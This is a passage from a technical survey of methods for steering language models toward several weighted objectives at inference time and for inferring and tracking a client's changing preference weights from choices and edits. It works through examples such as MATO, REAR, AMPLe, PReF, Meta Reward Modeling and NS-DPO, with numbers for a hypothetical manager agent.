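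MATO combines the prompted versions of the model much as multi-objective decoding combines specialists. It also includes a version whose prompt describes all the objectives, which keeps the text coherent. It then makes 80 small updates to the next-word probabilities to strengthen the effect of the preferences, without changing the model's parameters.

MATO also changes the weights while it writes. Before each word, it adds up the rewards so far for each objective and sets

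wₖ\* ∝ wₖ e^(−R̂ₖ(text so far)/τ).

Objectives that are behind gain weight, and those that are ahead lose it. The constant τ limits how far the weights can move from the client's. Suppose the client's early weights are (0.6, 0.3, 0.1), and the text has accumulated 1.8 points for speed and none for quality or compliance. With τ = 1, the paper's setting, the adjusted weights are about (0.2, 0.6, 0.2). The client will switch to these weights only after step 35, but the decoder has already moved to them because speed seems to be ahead.

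The limit also gets weaker as answers get longer. A lead of 1.8 points cancels a sixfold difference between two weights, whether the lead builds up over 20 words or 2,000. Luo and colleagues recognise that their running sum grows with length and preserves early imbalances. On 100 test questions, a moving average that counts older words progressively less gave slightly better results.

Rebalancing suits a client who wants no objective neglected, and it helped in tests where all the starting weights were equal. Each of 945 questions came with four preferences, and GPT-4o scored the answers from 1 to 5 on each preference. With Llama-3.1-8B, writing the preferences in the prompt gave an average score of 3.97, and the lowest score for each answer averaged 2.96. MATO raised these averages to 4.08 and 3.22. In a separate test that varied the weights on helpfulness and humour, MATO produced a better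 Pareto front than the other methods that need no training. But a client who puts 60% of the weight on speed may be willing to let compliance lag. Some decoders go further than rebalancing and always maximise the worst-served objective. That may be a reasonable fairness rule between several stakeholders, but it doesn't follow a single client's stated trade-off.

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *REAR*, use the same comparison of probabilities to choose between answers. The frozen model writes several candidates, and each gets the score

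S = log π₀(answer | question) + λ log(π₀(answer | question, preference) / π₀(answer | question)).

With λ = 1, an answer's score is its ordinary log-probability when the preference is in the prompt. Larger values give the preference more influence. Suppose answer A has log-probabilities of −40 without the preference and −41 with it, while answer B has −45 and −44. With λ = 1, A scores higher, at −41 to B's −44. With λ = 20, the paper's default, B scores higher, at −25 to A's −60, because the preference made B more likely and A less likely.

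On PrefEval, a test of whether models follow users' stated preferences, Qwen2.5-7B reached 67.0 with ordinary decoding. Choosing the best of 16 answers by this score raised the result to 74.1, and using the score to guide a search through partial answers raised it to 77.7. Harder versions of the test put unrelated conversation between the preference and the question. With five unrelated turns in between, ordinary decoding reached 13.3 and the guided search 33.4. With 100 turns, the results fell to 4.0 and 7.2, so the model rarely followed the preference even with the guided search.

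Zhang and colleagues' method has only one coefficient, λ, for the whole written preference. Adjusting it can give a sentence about speed and compliance more influence on the model's output, but does not set the balance between speed and compliance.

### Steering activations and answer length

MAT-Steer, which Nguyen and colleagues introduced in 2025, works on activations, the numbers that pass from one layer of the model to the next. It learns a vector vᵢ for each attribute, such as truthfulness or lack of bias, and changes the activation h to

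h′ = h + g₁(h)v₁ + … + gₖ(h)vₖ.

Each gate gᵢ is a number between 0 and 1 that depends on the activation, so the activations of words that need no correction change little. Training moves the activations of undesirable answers towards those of desirable ones, and it keeps the vectors nearly perpendicular to reduce interference between attributes. The method adds very little storage and computation.

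However, the gates depend on the text, not on the client's weights. An operator could multiply each vector by a weight, but doubling a vector may not double its effect because the later layers are nonlinear. A weight of 0.6 would therefore lack the precise meaning it has in multi-objective decoding.

Decoding can also steer an answer's length. In *Length Value Model* (April 2026), Zhang, Yang and colleagues trained a small network called LenVM to predict how much of an answer remains. Each token carries a fixed penalty, and later penalties are reduced by a discount factor γ, so a state with n tokens left has the value −(1 − γⁿ). With γ = 0.99, this is −0.39 for 50 remaining tokens and −0.87 for 200. The network is trained on answers the main model has already written, which nobody has to label.

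During generation, LenVM estimates this value for each likely next word. The decoder then raises the probability of words that lead to shorter answers, by an amount the operator can adjust continuously. With this method, Qwen2.5-3B solved about 63% of the school mathematics problems in GSM8K, with answers averaging roughly 200 tokens. Cutting answers off to reach the same average left only about 6% correct, but this is a weak baseline because a truncated solution usually contains no final answer. LenVM also did better than asking for a short answer in the prompt.

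LenVM can only favour short solutions that the main model could already write, whereas L1 was trained to keep to token budgets. LenVM also makes generation 4.55 times slower when it runs at every step, or 1.9 times slower when it skips words that the main model predicts with fairly high confidence. Even with skipping, an answer would have to be about half its usual length to finish sooner.

### Combining plans instead of words

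The same mathematics works for agents that plan movements. Li, Mustafa and colleagues (2026), in *TORA*, use diffusion models, which start with random noise and remove it step by step until a plan remains. They first train a general planner on recorded behaviour and then fine-tune a copy for each objective by comparing pairs of recordings. For speed, for example, the recording with the higher average speed wins. At every noise-removal step, the agent combines the copies' predictions:

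ε(plan) = w₁ε₁(plan) + … + wₖεₖ(plan).

Adding predictions here corresponds to multiplying probabilities in multi-objective decoding, because each prediction estimates the slope of a log-probability, and the logarithm of a product is a sum. As with words, the rule is exact only for finished results, so it is an approximation while the plans still contain noise. A separate model then infers which actions will produce the planned states.

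Li and colleagues found TORA's performance comparable to methods that use weights during training. To add an objective, developers train one more planner and leave the others unchanged. *MODULI* (2024) describes the weight-conditioned alternative, a single diffusion planner that takes the weights as an input. Its developers were responding to an earlier method whose front had large gaps at weights missing from the training data. TORA avoids this problem because it never trains on weights, but it relies on the combined predictions making sense. If the speed planner passes an obstacle on the left and the energy-saving planner passes it on the right, a rough average of the two could steer the agent into the obstacle.

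### Where guided decoding fails

A reward model can rank finished answers correctly and still reward the wrong words, because a comparison between two answers shows which one was preferred but not which words made the difference. Small word-level errors also accumulate. If a reward model wrongly adds 0.02 to the log-probability of each word in a certain style, a 200-word answer in that style becomes about 55 times more likely than it should be. Lowering β strengthens the guidance but also amplifies these errors.

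The weights may also give only coarse control over a single answer. In one example from Xie and colleagues, a user asks how to vandalise a classroom. The PARM-guided model gave the same refusal at harmlessness weights of 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9. When the weight on helpfulness fell from 0.6 to 0.5, the answer's helpfulness score rose from 3.8 to 11.1. Averages over many prompts hide such jumps, but they could affect a manager that chooses a plan only once every few weeks.

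No form of guidance can supply knowledge that the frozen model lacks. If the model does not know a regulation, raising the weight on compliance will at best produce text that sounds more compliant. Guidance may also fail to produce behaviour that the model is capable of but rarely shows. If the frozen model gives "review" a probability of 0.001 and guidance multiplies its odds by nine, the probability rises only to about 0.009. Choosing between finished answers has the same limit. If one answer in a hundred is good enough, a batch of 16 has only about a 15% chance of containing one.

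Slow decoding can cancel the benefit of adapting, because speed is often one of the client's objectives. In the example project, if slow decoding cut every plan's speed score by about 32%, even a manager that picked the best plan at every step would do no better than one that always chose B with an ordinary decoder.

### When a weight-conditioned policy is the better choice

The table compares what each method needs for k objectives.

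| Method | Prepared in advance | Run for each answer |
|---|---|---|
| Rewarded Soups | k fine-tuned models | one averaged model |
| Multi-objective decoding | k fine-tuned models | k models |
| GenARM | k reward models | frozen model and k reward models |
| PARM or UniARM | one reward model | frozen model and one reward model |
| MATO | nothing | frozen model under k + 2 prompts |
| REAR | nothing | frozen model, usually 16 answers |
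| MAT-Steer | k small vectors with gates | one model |
| Weight-conditioned policy | one fine-tuned model | one model |

A weight-conditioned policy is usually better when the operator can train the main model, the objectives are settled, and the system will produce a lot of text. In Luo and colleagues' timings, Rewards-in-Context, which trains a model on target scores in its prompt, took 3.4 hours to train and 0.05 seconds to generate each token. MATO needed no training but took 0.16 seconds per token. On the same hardware, Rewards-in-Context would take less total time than MATO after about 110,000 tokens, or a few hundred long answers. A busy manager agent could write that much in a day. MATO can run its prompts in parallel, which reduces the delay to between 0.12 and 0.15 seconds per token but uses more of the hardware at once.

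In the same experiments, the methods that involved training followed the weights more smoothly than MATO, but their answers generally scored lower. However, MAESTRO's results against Bone Soups show that training on many weights can work at least as well as merging specialists.

Combining components during generation makes more sense when the main model is too large to fine-tune or when new objectives keep appearing. For each new objective, GenARM and TORA need one new component, while MATO needs only a sentence. PARM and UniARM need further training of the reward model but not the main model. If the client has only a few objectives and can describe them in words, an ordinary prompt is worth trying first. In Luo and colleagues' tests, prompting scored 4.31 and MATO scored 4.33 with two objectives. With ten, they scored 2.97 and 3.15.

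An operator who accesses a model through a provider may have few methods available. Averaging parameters and steering activations require access to the model's internals, and guided decoding requires its next-word probabilities, which many providers don't fully reveal. The operator can still generate several complete answers, score them with a separate model, and choose one.

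## Inferring the weights from a few corrections

Clients rarely state their weights, but they choose between drafts, edit them and send them back. A manager can treat each of these corrections as evidence about the weights and combine them using Bayes' rule, which shifts probability toward the weights that better predict what the client did.

Suppose the manager in the example project knows that the client holds either the early weights (0.6, 0.3, 0.1) or the late ones (0.1, 0.3, 0.6), and considers them equally likely. It offers plans A and C, and the client picks C. Assume that clients choose by a logistic rule with a sharpness of 10, so that the probability of picking C is σ(10 × (C's total − A's total)). Under the late weights, the totals are 0.80 and 0.39, which makes the probability σ(4.1), or 0.98. Under the early weights, they are 0.45 and 0.69, and the probability is σ(−2.4), or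 0.08. The probability of the late weights therefore rises from 0.5 to

0.98 / (0.98 + 0.08) = 0.92.

If the client then picks C over B, a choice with probability 0.86 under the late weights and 0.10 under the early ones, the probability of the late weights rises to 0.99.

### What a choice leaves open

Two choices were enough only because the manager was considering just two sets of weights. A client with the middle weights (0.2, 0.6, 0.2) would also pick C over A 90% of the time. If all three sets of weights start out equally likely, the first choice nearly rules out the early weights but leaves the late weights with a probability of 0.50 and the middle weights with 0.46. After the second choice, those probabilities are 0.68 and 0.31. Plan C beats A on both quality and compliance, so picking it doesn't show which of the two the client wanted.

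A choice narrows down the weights even less when they aren't limited to a list of candidates. C has a higher total than A under 66% of all possible weight vectors, so even a perfectly reliable choice of C over A rules out only 34% of them.

A pair of plans is more informative when the remaining candidate weights would lead to different choices. Plans B and C have almost the same quality, so the choice between them depends mostly on how the client weighs speed against compliance. C wins under 44% of weight vectors and B under 56%, so either answer rules out about half of them. A and B are a poor pair for telling the early client from the late one because the early client is nearly indifferent between them. A choice of B would raise the probability of the late weights only to 0.67. If one plan dominates the other, the answer gives no information about the weights, though it may show whether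 the client is paying attention.

Oh, Lee and Ok (2024), in *Comparison-based Active Preference Learning for Multi-dimensional Personalization*, turned this into a procedure, AMPLe. It keeps a probability for every weight vector, asks the user about the pair whose outcome is hardest to predict, and updates the probabilities based on the answer. The final estimate then goes to a weight-conditioned model.

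When it updates, AMPLe departs from the logistic rule and multiplies the probability of every weight vector that agrees with the choice by 1 − γ, and of every other vector by γ, where γ is a small number such as 0.1. After the choice of C over A, the logistic rule slightly favours a client who cares only about compliance over one with the late weights, because the extreme weights give that choice a higher probability (0.998 against 0.984). Oh and colleagues prove that an estimate built with the logistic rule may never converge on the true weights, for example when the update assumes the wrong sharpness.

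This also reduces the effect of mistakes. Suppose there are again two candidates, and a client with the late weights picks A over C by accident. The logistic update cuts the probability of the late weights from 0.5 to 0.02, and the two correct choices above then raise it only to 0.64. With γ = 0.1, the mistake cuts it to 0.10, and the same two choices raise it to 0.90.

In simulations with four objectives, AMPLe's estimate converged within 20 comparisons for a perfectly consistent user and within 40 for one who made some mistakes. With three objectives, answers based on its estimates beat those based on randomly chosen pairs about 76% of the time. These figures are probably optimistic, since the simulated users had fixed weights and chose by a weighted sum of exactly the scores available to AMPLe.

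### Pushes, edits and total scores

Learning an objective from corrections is older than language models. Robots used to treat a push from a person as a disturbance and return to their original path. In 2017, Bajcsy and colleagues treated the push as information about what the robot should be optimising. Their robot arm estimates the path that the person seems to want, compares its features with those of the planned path, and shifts its weights in the direction of the difference. If someone pushes the arm down while it carries a cup, it gives more weight to staying near the table and replans the rest of the movement. The push may also tilt the cup by accident, and the robot could wrongly infer that the person wants the cup tilted. A follow-up in 2018 reduced this risk by changing the weight on only one feature per correction.

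Coactive learning, which Shivaswamy and Joachims introduced in 2012, uses almost the same update and suits a client who edits drafts. The system delivers a result, the user returns an improved version, and the new estimate is

new weights = old weights + scores of the returned version − scores of the delivered version.

Suppose the manager still holds the early weights and delivers a plan A draft scoring (0.9, 0.4, 0.3). The client edits it and returns a version scoring (0.8, 0.5, 0.5). The manager's estimate of the weights becomes (0.5, 0.4, 0.3), under which A, B and C total 0.70, 0.79 and 0.69, so the manager switches to B. These weights no longer sum to one, but rescaling them doesn't change the plans' ranking. The client never has to produce the ideal draft. If each edit closes at least a fixed fraction of the gap to the best possible result, the average regret after n corrections shrinks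 in proportion to 1/√n. Fixing only typos would not meet this condition.

The agent that Yang, Sun and Narasimhan trained in 2019 infers hidden weights from total scores. It feeds different weight vectors into its trained network and moves towards those that earn higher scores. Total scores carry far more information than choices do. If the client reported that plan A was worth 0.39 and plan B 0.615, the manager could solve for all three weights exactly, since they also sum to one. But a client who can score each plan could probably have stated the weights directly.

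Gao and colleagues (2024) use a language model to describe a user's preferences in words instead of numerical weights. The model infers each description from the user's edits, and the system stores it and retrieves it when the user next asks for something similar. This keeps a preference about emails from being applied to summaries, but a description such as "prefers more careful work" doesn't specify how much speed the user would give up for it.

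### When nobody has named the objectives

All the numerical methods so far need scores on known objectives. Shenfeld, Faltings and colleagues (2025), in *Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization*, learn the objectives from data instead. Their method, PReF, starts with many users' choices between the same pairs of answers and looks for a small number of shared reward functions that explain them. User i's reward for answer y to prompt x is

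rᵢ(x, y) = λᵢ · φ(x, y),

where φ is the list of shared rewards and λᵢ is the user's own vector. Once φ is fixed, fitting λ to a new user is ordinary logistic regression, which has a single best solution and needs little computation. PReF also chooses its questions actively. It writes two answers that differ along the direction in which the estimate of λ is least certain.

The shared rewards have no fixed meaning, because the predictions would stay the same if training doubled every entry of φ and halved every entry of λ. They would also stay the same if it mixed the entries of φ in any reversible way and adjusted λ to compensate. Shenfeld and colleagues asked GPT-4 to label the main directions, and some of the labels were recognisable, such as informal versus formal. A client who wants to see how much weight compliance gets would still need labels like these, and they could be wrong.

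With PReF, about 15 actively chosen comparisons worked as well as more than 40 random ones. Gains levelled off at around six shared rewards. In a test with 28 volunteers, the researchers fitted each person's vector to 15 choices and then offered 15 more pairs of answers. Each pair had a standard GPT-4o answer and a version adjusted to that person. The volunteers preferred the adjusted version 67% of the time, with a 95% confidence interval of 57% to 77%. Some of this preference may come from changes that most people like. Offering each volunteer answers fitted to someone else would show how much depended on the individual vector.

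Fifteen comparisons take a few minutes in one sitting. If the manager instead waits for the client to send back drafts, and one comes back every five steps, collecting fifteen takes 75 steps of a 100-step project.

### MAML and Meta Reward Modeling

A better starting guess reduces the number of comparisons needed. Model-agnostic meta-learning (MAML), which Finn, Abbeel and Levine introduced in 2017, trains a starting point specifically so that a few examples will be enough to adapt it. Here each user counts as a separate task, and training runs two nested loops. The inner loop imitates meeting a new user. It takes a few of user i's choices and moves the parameters one or more steps from the shared start:

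θᵢ = θ − α∇Lᵢ(θ),

where Lᵢ is the prediction error on those choices and α is the step size. The outer loop measures how well each θᵢ predicts the same user's other choices, and changes the shared start θ to reduce that error. It therefore judges the start by the results after adaptation.

The best starting weight can differ from the average user's weight. Suppose one client's weight on compliance is 0.1 and another's is 0.6. One inner step closes half of the gap between the starting weight and the first client's weight, but only a fifth of the gap for the second client, whose choices provide less information about compliance. Starting from the average, 0.35, leaves errors of 0.125 and 0.20. Starting from 0.46 leaves errors of 0.18 and 0.11, and the total squared error is about 19% smaller. MAML moves the starting weight towards the client who is harder to learn about.

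Meta Reward Modeling, published in January 2026, applies this to reward factorization. In *One Adapts to Any*, Cai, Li and colleagues (2026) train two shared reward functions and a shared starting vector of two numbers. For a new user, the method takes one or a few gradient steps on only those two numbers. Because the shared reward functions stay fixed and no policy is involved, the adaptation does not count as retraining. During training, the outer loop gives more weight to users whose choices remain hard to predict after the inner step.

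Cai and colleagues tested the method on two sets of real people's choices. PRISM has 1,287 users with about six conversations each, half of which were used for adaptation. The Reddit set has 40 people who compared summaries, with 50 comparisons for each new person. The table gives the percentage of new users' held-out choices that each method predicted correctly. The baseline SynthesizeMe writes a description of the user from past choices and adds it to a prompt. LoRe and variational preference learning (VPL) are other ways to represent a user as a short vector.

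| Method | PRISM | Reddit summaries |
|---|---|---|
| One reward model for everyone | 64.2 | 67.8 |
| VPL | 64.0 | 67.7 |
| LoRe | 63.1 | 68.6 |
| SynthesizeMe | 64.5 | 68.0 |
| Meta Reward Modeling, older features | 64.9 | 69.0 |
| Meta Reward Modeling, newer features | **65.2** | **69.6** |

Predicting a new user's choices from a few of their earlier ones gave only small gains over a single shared reward model, 1.0 point on PRISM and 1.8 on Reddit. Part of that comes from better inputs, because most of the baselines used features from an older pretrained reward model. With the same older features, the lead over the best baseline is 0.4 points on both datasets. Meta-learning seems to be the most useful component. Fitting each user's weights without it lowered accuracy for new PRISM users from 64.9% to 63.1%.

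For the worst-served tenth of new users, accuracy was 37.9%, which is worse than guessing. This is partly chance, since each PRISM user has only a few test choices and the researchers picked out the lowest scores afterwards. But without the extra emphasis on difficult users, accuracy for the worst-served tenth was 37.2%, so the emphasis did little to help.

Some meta-learning methods update the main model itself. In *Meta-Learning Preferences for Multilingual LLM Alignment*, Lin, Son and colleagues (2026) use MAML to adapt models to languages with little preference data. One version updates the whole reward model and then trains a policy against it, while the other updates the policy directly. With 100 comparisons in the new language, this approach raised win rates by up to 33.4% over standard training. Using either version to respond to a client's change of mind would count as retraining.

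### A vector, a latent variable or a longer prompt

Like PReF, LoRe (Bose et al., 2025) uses shared reward functions and fits a separate vector for each person. Fitting each vector from scratch is unreliable when there is little feedback. On PRISM, LoRe did worse than treating all users the same, but on Reddit, where people made more comparisons, it was the best of the earlier methods.

VPL, which Poddar and colleagues introduced in 2024, adapts to a new user with a single pass through a trained encoder network, without any fitting. The encoder takes the user's choices and outputs a latent variable, a list of numbers with no assigned meaning, which the reward model uses as an extra input. This is fast, but the encoder must have learned in advance what each pattern of choices implies. Shenfeld and colleagues compared VPL with PReF on simulated users, measuring how often each method's answers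 beat the unadapted model's. VPL's win rate rose from 78% after 5 choices to 80% after 20, while PReF's rose from 77% to 85%.

Few-shot preference optimization (FSPO), which Singh and colleagues introduced in 2025, puts the user's past choices in the prompt. Developers first train the policy on many users, mostly synthetic, so that it learns to write what each user would prefer, given their past choices. After training, a correction can be added to the prompt as text. The method produces no separate estimate of the weights to pass to a reward model or show the client, so a mistaken reading of the choices is hard to spot before it affects the work.

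| Method | What a new user's choices change | Retraining? |
|---|---|---|
| PReF, LoRe | a user vector, fitted from scratch | no |
| Meta Reward Modeling | a user vector, adjusted from a learned start | no |
| VPL | a latent variable, computed by an encoder | no |
| FSPO | the text of the prompt | no |
| Lin and colleagues' MAML methods | the whole reward model or the policy | yes |

Asking users to describe their preferences did worse than PReF in one comparison. Participants in PRISM had each written instructions for a model. Answers that followed these instructions beat unadapted ones 61.9% of the time, compared with 76.7% for PReF after five choices and 80.2% after ten. But language models playing the participants both made the choices and judged the answers, so PReF had learned from the same kind of judge that later scored it.

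For the example project, where the objectives have names and scores, the simplest option is to estimate three weights directly. The client can read and correct the estimates, and the manager can pass them to any weight-conditioned policy. Learned factors are more useful for matters of taste that nobody has listed.

### Binary choices and response times

Inferring a user's reward weights from choices placed in a model's context can fail when the user is unlike the people in its training data. Sun, Xu and Wei (2026) proved this in *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling* for a transformer with one layer of linear attention, a simplified version of the attention used in language models. The model multiplies each of the user's choices by the difference in features between the two options, averages the results, and applies a fixed linear rule to turn that average into reward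 weights.

The average does not grow in proportion to the strength of a preference. If the options differ by 1 on a single feature and each choice counts as +1 or −1, a user whose preference has strength d makes an average choice of tanh(d/2), which can never exceed 1. A strength of 1 gives 0.46, and a strength of 4 gives 0.96. A linear rule tuned to users with a strength of 1 multiplies the average by 2.16, so it would estimate a strength of 4 as 2.1. More choices make the average more precise but do not remove this error.

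Logistic regression can recover the weights from enough binary choices, provided that the pairs are varied and the user is not perfectly consistent. How consistently the user picks one option over another shows how strong the preference is. A client with the late weights picks C over A 98% of the time and one with the middle weights 90% of the time, so enough repeated choices would tell them apart. Sun and colleagues describe adaptation from binary choices as impossible even for expressive transformers with unlimited data, but their proof applies only to the linear rule.

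Their remedy is to record how long people take to choose, because strong preferences usually lead to quick decisions. They use a standard model from psychology in which evidence drifts noisily towards one of two boundaries and the person decides on reaching one. In that model,

d = ½ × (average choice / average response time).

For strengths of 1 and 4, the average times are 0.23 and 0.12 in the model's units, and the formula recovers both strengths exactly. A linear rule then works for any user.

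In simulations, GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, correctly predicted 69.4% of unfamiliar users' choices without response times and 87.5% with them. Response times raised the linear-attention model's accuracy from 78.3% to 89.1%. For users like those in training, they slightly reduced both models' accuracy. In data from 42 people choosing between pairs of snacks, response times raised accuracy on unfamiliar people from 63.1% to 70.5% when there were 16 earlier choices to learn from, and from 58.1% to 60.5% when there were only four.

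The formula needs averages, which in the theory come from several people who share the same preferences. A single client who answers each question once gives a much noisier signal. The time a client takes to return a draft also depends on interruptions such as meetings and lunch, so response times are useful only for quick comparisons on a screen. Sun and colleagues acknowledge that these times may be hard to collect in practice.

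### Learning how much a user will pay

A model router sends each question to a cheap or an expensive language model. *Learning to Route LLMs from Implicit Cost-Performance Preferences via Meta-Learning* (Zeng, Tang and Ding, 2026) introduces MetaRouter, which learns the user's trade-off between quality and cost instead of asking the user to set it. At the start, MetaRouter shows the user both models' answers with their prices and asks which is the better deal. An encoder turns each choice into a list of numbers and averages the lists. The router takes this average as an input along with each new question. As in VPL, adaptation changes no parameters.

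MetaRouter performed well after about six choices. After 18, it agreed with the ideal decision about 86% of the time, and further choices added little. On one set of questions, its hypervolume was 0.844, compared with 0.776 for the best competing router. It did less well on unfamiliar competition mathematics, where a simpler router covered more of the front, with a hypervolume of 0.626 compared with MetaRouter's 0.567.

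Six choices were enough partly because the problem is small. The simulated users differed only in a single weight with ten possible settings, and four ideal yes-or-no questions could identify the right one. A client with five to seven objectives, as in the Manager Agent Gym workflows, would need to make many more choices. MetaRouter also averages all the choices equally, which assumes that the user's preferences stay fixed while it collects them. If the client changed priorities halfway through, the average would match neither the old priorities nor the new ones.

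### Whether GenARM and MAT-Steer infer weights

Masters and colleagues suggested that test-time alignment and meta-learning could "infer fresh weight vectors from a few stakeholder corrections". They cited the papers that introduced MAT-Steer and GenARM as support, but neither method does this.

*GenARM* (Xu, Sehwag and colleagues, 2024) calls the weights user-specific coefficients. Someone has to set them when the model runs, as the method has no step for estimating them. Xie and colleagues likewise describe it as combining reward models "according to a given preference vector". The comparisons used to train GenARM's reward models beforehand don't show how one client ranks the objectives.

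MAT-Steer is further from the suggestion, because its gates don't depend on the client. *Multi-Attribute Steering of Language Models via Targeted Intervention* (2025) attributes much of MAT-Steer's success to intervening on the right words. In a later study, *Orthogonal and Parametrized Multi-Attribute Steering of LLMs* (2026), the operator chooses the steering strength. That study tried to replicate MAT-Steer's experiments with truthfulness, toxicity and bias each steered at a fixed setting of +1.

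The suggestion is still reasonable, but it lacks a way to estimate the weights, which AMPLe, PReF or a few lines of Bayes' rule can supply. PReF already fits a user's vector from choices and then follows it, using guided decoding or choosing between several answers. Masters and colleagues asked for something harder in one respect, because their client's weights change during the work. AMPLe, Meta Reward Modeling and MetaRouter all assume that the weights stay fixed while the system learns them.

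### Corrections that mislead

The largest gains in this research come from tests on simulated users. A simulated user typically applies one fixed preference to every pair, and in AMPLe's and MetaRouter's tests that preference was a formula over known scores. Real people get tired, care about things that nobody scored, and may not have a settled view. On simulated users, PReF's predictions were 10–15% better than a single reward model's after fewer than ten answers. Cai and colleagues tested earlier methods on real PRISM users, and none improved on a single reward model by more than 0.3 points. The two studies use different measures and methods, so the comparison is rough, but a designer should expect results closer to those from real users.

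Asking more questions can't solve the problem of a user whose combination of priorities the training data didn't cover. If everyone in that data who valued compliance also valued quality, a factorization may merge the two into one factor. No user vector could then describe a client who wants the paperwork done properly but doesn't mind clumsy prose. The fitted vector would be a compromise, and the manager would keep polishing the prose. The manager can check for this by testing whether its estimate predicts the client's latest choices. If the predictions are still poor after 10 or 15 comparisons, the set of objectives is probably incomplete, and the manager should ask the client what is missing.

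A correction may also concern a fact instead of a priority. Suppose the client returns a plan A draft because it contains errors, and its real quality was 0.2, not the 0.4 the manager recorded. Using Bayes' rule, the manager will account for the complaint by raising the weight on quality. It will then slow down every later task, when it only needed to fix its scoring.

The most common mistake may be to read a passing remark as a lasting priority. A client who says "Take more care with this one" might say it only because the report is going to the board. In the two-candidate example, if the manager thinks there is an even chance that such a special reason made the client pick C over A, whatever the weights, the choice raises the probability of the late weights to 0.65 instead of 0.92. That is enough to justify redoing the current draft with more care, but it is weak grounds for changing how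 the remaining work is done. Asking the client whether the request applies to the rest of the project is often the quickest way to find out, and the answer could be more informative than several further comparisons.

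## Noticing that the preferences have changed

A manager that has learned the client's weights well can be slow to notice when they change. In the last example, two choices left the manager 99% sure that the client held the late weights (0.1, 0.3, 0.6) rather than the early ones (0.6, 0.3, 0.1). Suppose the client now wants speed again and picks plan A over plan C. A client with the early weights would do that 92% of the time, and one with the late weights only 1.6%. Bayes' rule raises the probability of the early weights from 0.01 to only 0.36, so the manager continues with plan C.

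The calculation goes wrong because it assumes that the client has held one set of weights throughout. Suppose the manager instead allows a 5% chance, before each choice, that the client has switched from one set to the other. The probability of the early weights is then 0.01 × 0.95 + 0.99 × 0.05 = 0.059 before the choice, and afterwards it is

0.059 × 0.917 / (0.059 × 0.917 + 0.941 × 0.016) = 0.78.

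The manager now moves to plan B, which has the highest expected total at that level of doubt.

This allowance also produces false alarms. A client whose weights haven't changed will pick A over C by accident 1.6% of the time, and the manager will react in the same way. It recovers fairly quickly, since one correct choice brings the probability of the late weights back to about 0.80. Slips are more common when the plans are closer, and a client with the late weights picks B over C 14% of the time. Such a slip raises the probability of the early weights to 0.29 with a 5% allowance, so the manager stays with C, but to 0.63 with a 20% allowance, so the manager wrongly switches to B. If the client responds every five steps, the example project has about 20 responses and two real shifts, so an allowance of around 10% would be realistic.

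Few methods for learning a user's weights account for changes in preferences. Cai and colleagues point out that such changes are hard to study because existing datasets mostly record what people want at a single moment. *Provably Efficient Personalized Multi-Objective Bandits with Proactive Conversational Queries* (2026), whose system asks users which objectives matter most to them, also leaves changing preferences to future work.

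### Discounting, windows and change points

Statisticians have several standard ways to stop old data from dominating an estimate. Discounting gives each observation less weight as it ages. A sliding window keeps only the most recent observations. Change-point detection estimates when the last change happened and relies mainly on data from after it. The table applies simple versions of these methods to a client who has picked C over A ten times and then starts picking A.

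| Method | Probability of early weights after one choice of A | Choices of A needed to pass 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Assume fixed weights | almost 0 | 7 |
| Discount old evidence by 20% at each new choice | 0.008 | 2 |
| Keep only the last five choices | 0.003 | 2 |
| Allow a 5% chance of change before each choice | 0.76 | 1 |

Discounting and the window ignore a single slip, an advantage over the 5% allowance, but they also discard good evidence when nothing has changed. That matters when the manager has a lot to learn. PReF needed about 15 well-chosen comparisons to fit a new user's vector, so a window of five would be too small.

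The standard method of change-point detection comes from *Bayesian Online Changepoint Detection* (Adams and MacKay, 2007). It keeps a probability for every possible run length, the number of observations since the last change. When a new observation arrives, the method checks how well each run length predicted it. Each run then either grows by one, with probability 1 − H, or resets to zero, with probability H, where H is the hazard rate. A constant hazard rate of 5% means expecting a change every 20 observations. *Bayesian Online Change Point Detection for Baseline Shifts* (2022) uses the hazard rate in the same way, to adjust the method's sensitivity.

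Adams and MacKay tested their method on readings from a drilled well, stock-market returns and the dates of coal-mining disasters, all of which supply far more data than a client does. Their method also assumes that the values after a change are independent of those before it. A client who raises the weight on quality probably still cares somewhat about speed, so a manager that starts from scratch will waste corrections relearning that preference.

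Old weights may also come back, as they did when the client in the example went back to prioritising speed. Run and Ding (2026), in *In-Context Reinforcement Learning under Non-Stationarity*, survey agents that adapt through their input while their parameters stay fixed, and point out that stale evidence can become useful again when earlier conditions return. In a test in *SPRInG* (2026), researchers replaced one user's writing with another's for two periods and then switched back, and their personalised model recovered. That model updates its parameters, so it counts as retraining, but a manager with a fixed policy can get a similar benefit by keeping an old estimate instead of deleting it.

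### Non-stationary DPO

Son, Bankes and colleagues (2024), in *Right Now, Wrong Then*, built discounting into direct preference optimization (DPO). Ordinary DPO counts every comparison between answers equally, however old it is. Their version, NS-DPO, minimises

−Σ γ^(T − t − 1) log σ(h),

where t is the time of the comparison, T is the present and γ is a number below 1. The quantity h measures how strongly the policy favours the winning answer over the losing one, compared with the model it started from. With γ = 0.95, the newest comparison counts in full and one made 20 time steps earlier counts for 36% as much.

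NS-DPO was tested on Llama-2-7B with simulated drift. In one dataset, one reward model labelled the comparisons up to a certain date and another labelled the later ones. When the switch came late and reversed most of the labels, NS-DPO predicted current preferences up to about 20 percentage points more accurately than the methods that ignore time, because few of the comparisons reflected the new preferences. In another dataset, opinions drifted gradually from those of Americans to those of Germans, Japanese or Brazilians. NS-DPO's accuracy stayed above 60%, while ordinary DPO's fell to around 55%. Adding the date to the prompt hardly helped. When preferences didn't drift, NS-DPO did as well as DPO.

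A sliding-window version reached similar accuracy in a small synthetic test, but it trained more slowly and was more sensitive to the choice of window length. Its best window was 33 time steps, almost exactly how long the preferences had been stable. NS-DPO worked with a wide range of discounts in that test. But in one set of language-model experiments, Son and colleagues calculated the discount γ from the true date of the change, which nobody would know in practice.

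NS-DPO still follows a single drifting score, a limitation that Masters and colleagues noted in work of this kind. The trained policy doesn't show whether quality or compliance gained weight, and following the next change requires training again. NS-DPO also doesn't detect changes, since it discounts old choices at the same rate whether or not preferences have changed. A manager could use the same discounting when estimating the client's three weights, without retraining the policy.

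### How late the manager can be

After step 35, a manager that still uses A instead of B loses 0.25 points per step. After step 70, a manager that still uses B instead of C loses 0.185 points per step. A manager that notices both shifts L steps late therefore loses 0.435L points over the project. Perfect adaptation beats always choosing B by 6.4 points, so adapting late is better than always choosing B only if L is below 14.8.

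If the client responds every five steps, the manager can wait for two responses after each shift. Waiting that long loses up to 4.35 points, which leaves room to lose about two more to false alarms and questions. If the manager waits for a third response, it would have done better to choose B from the start.

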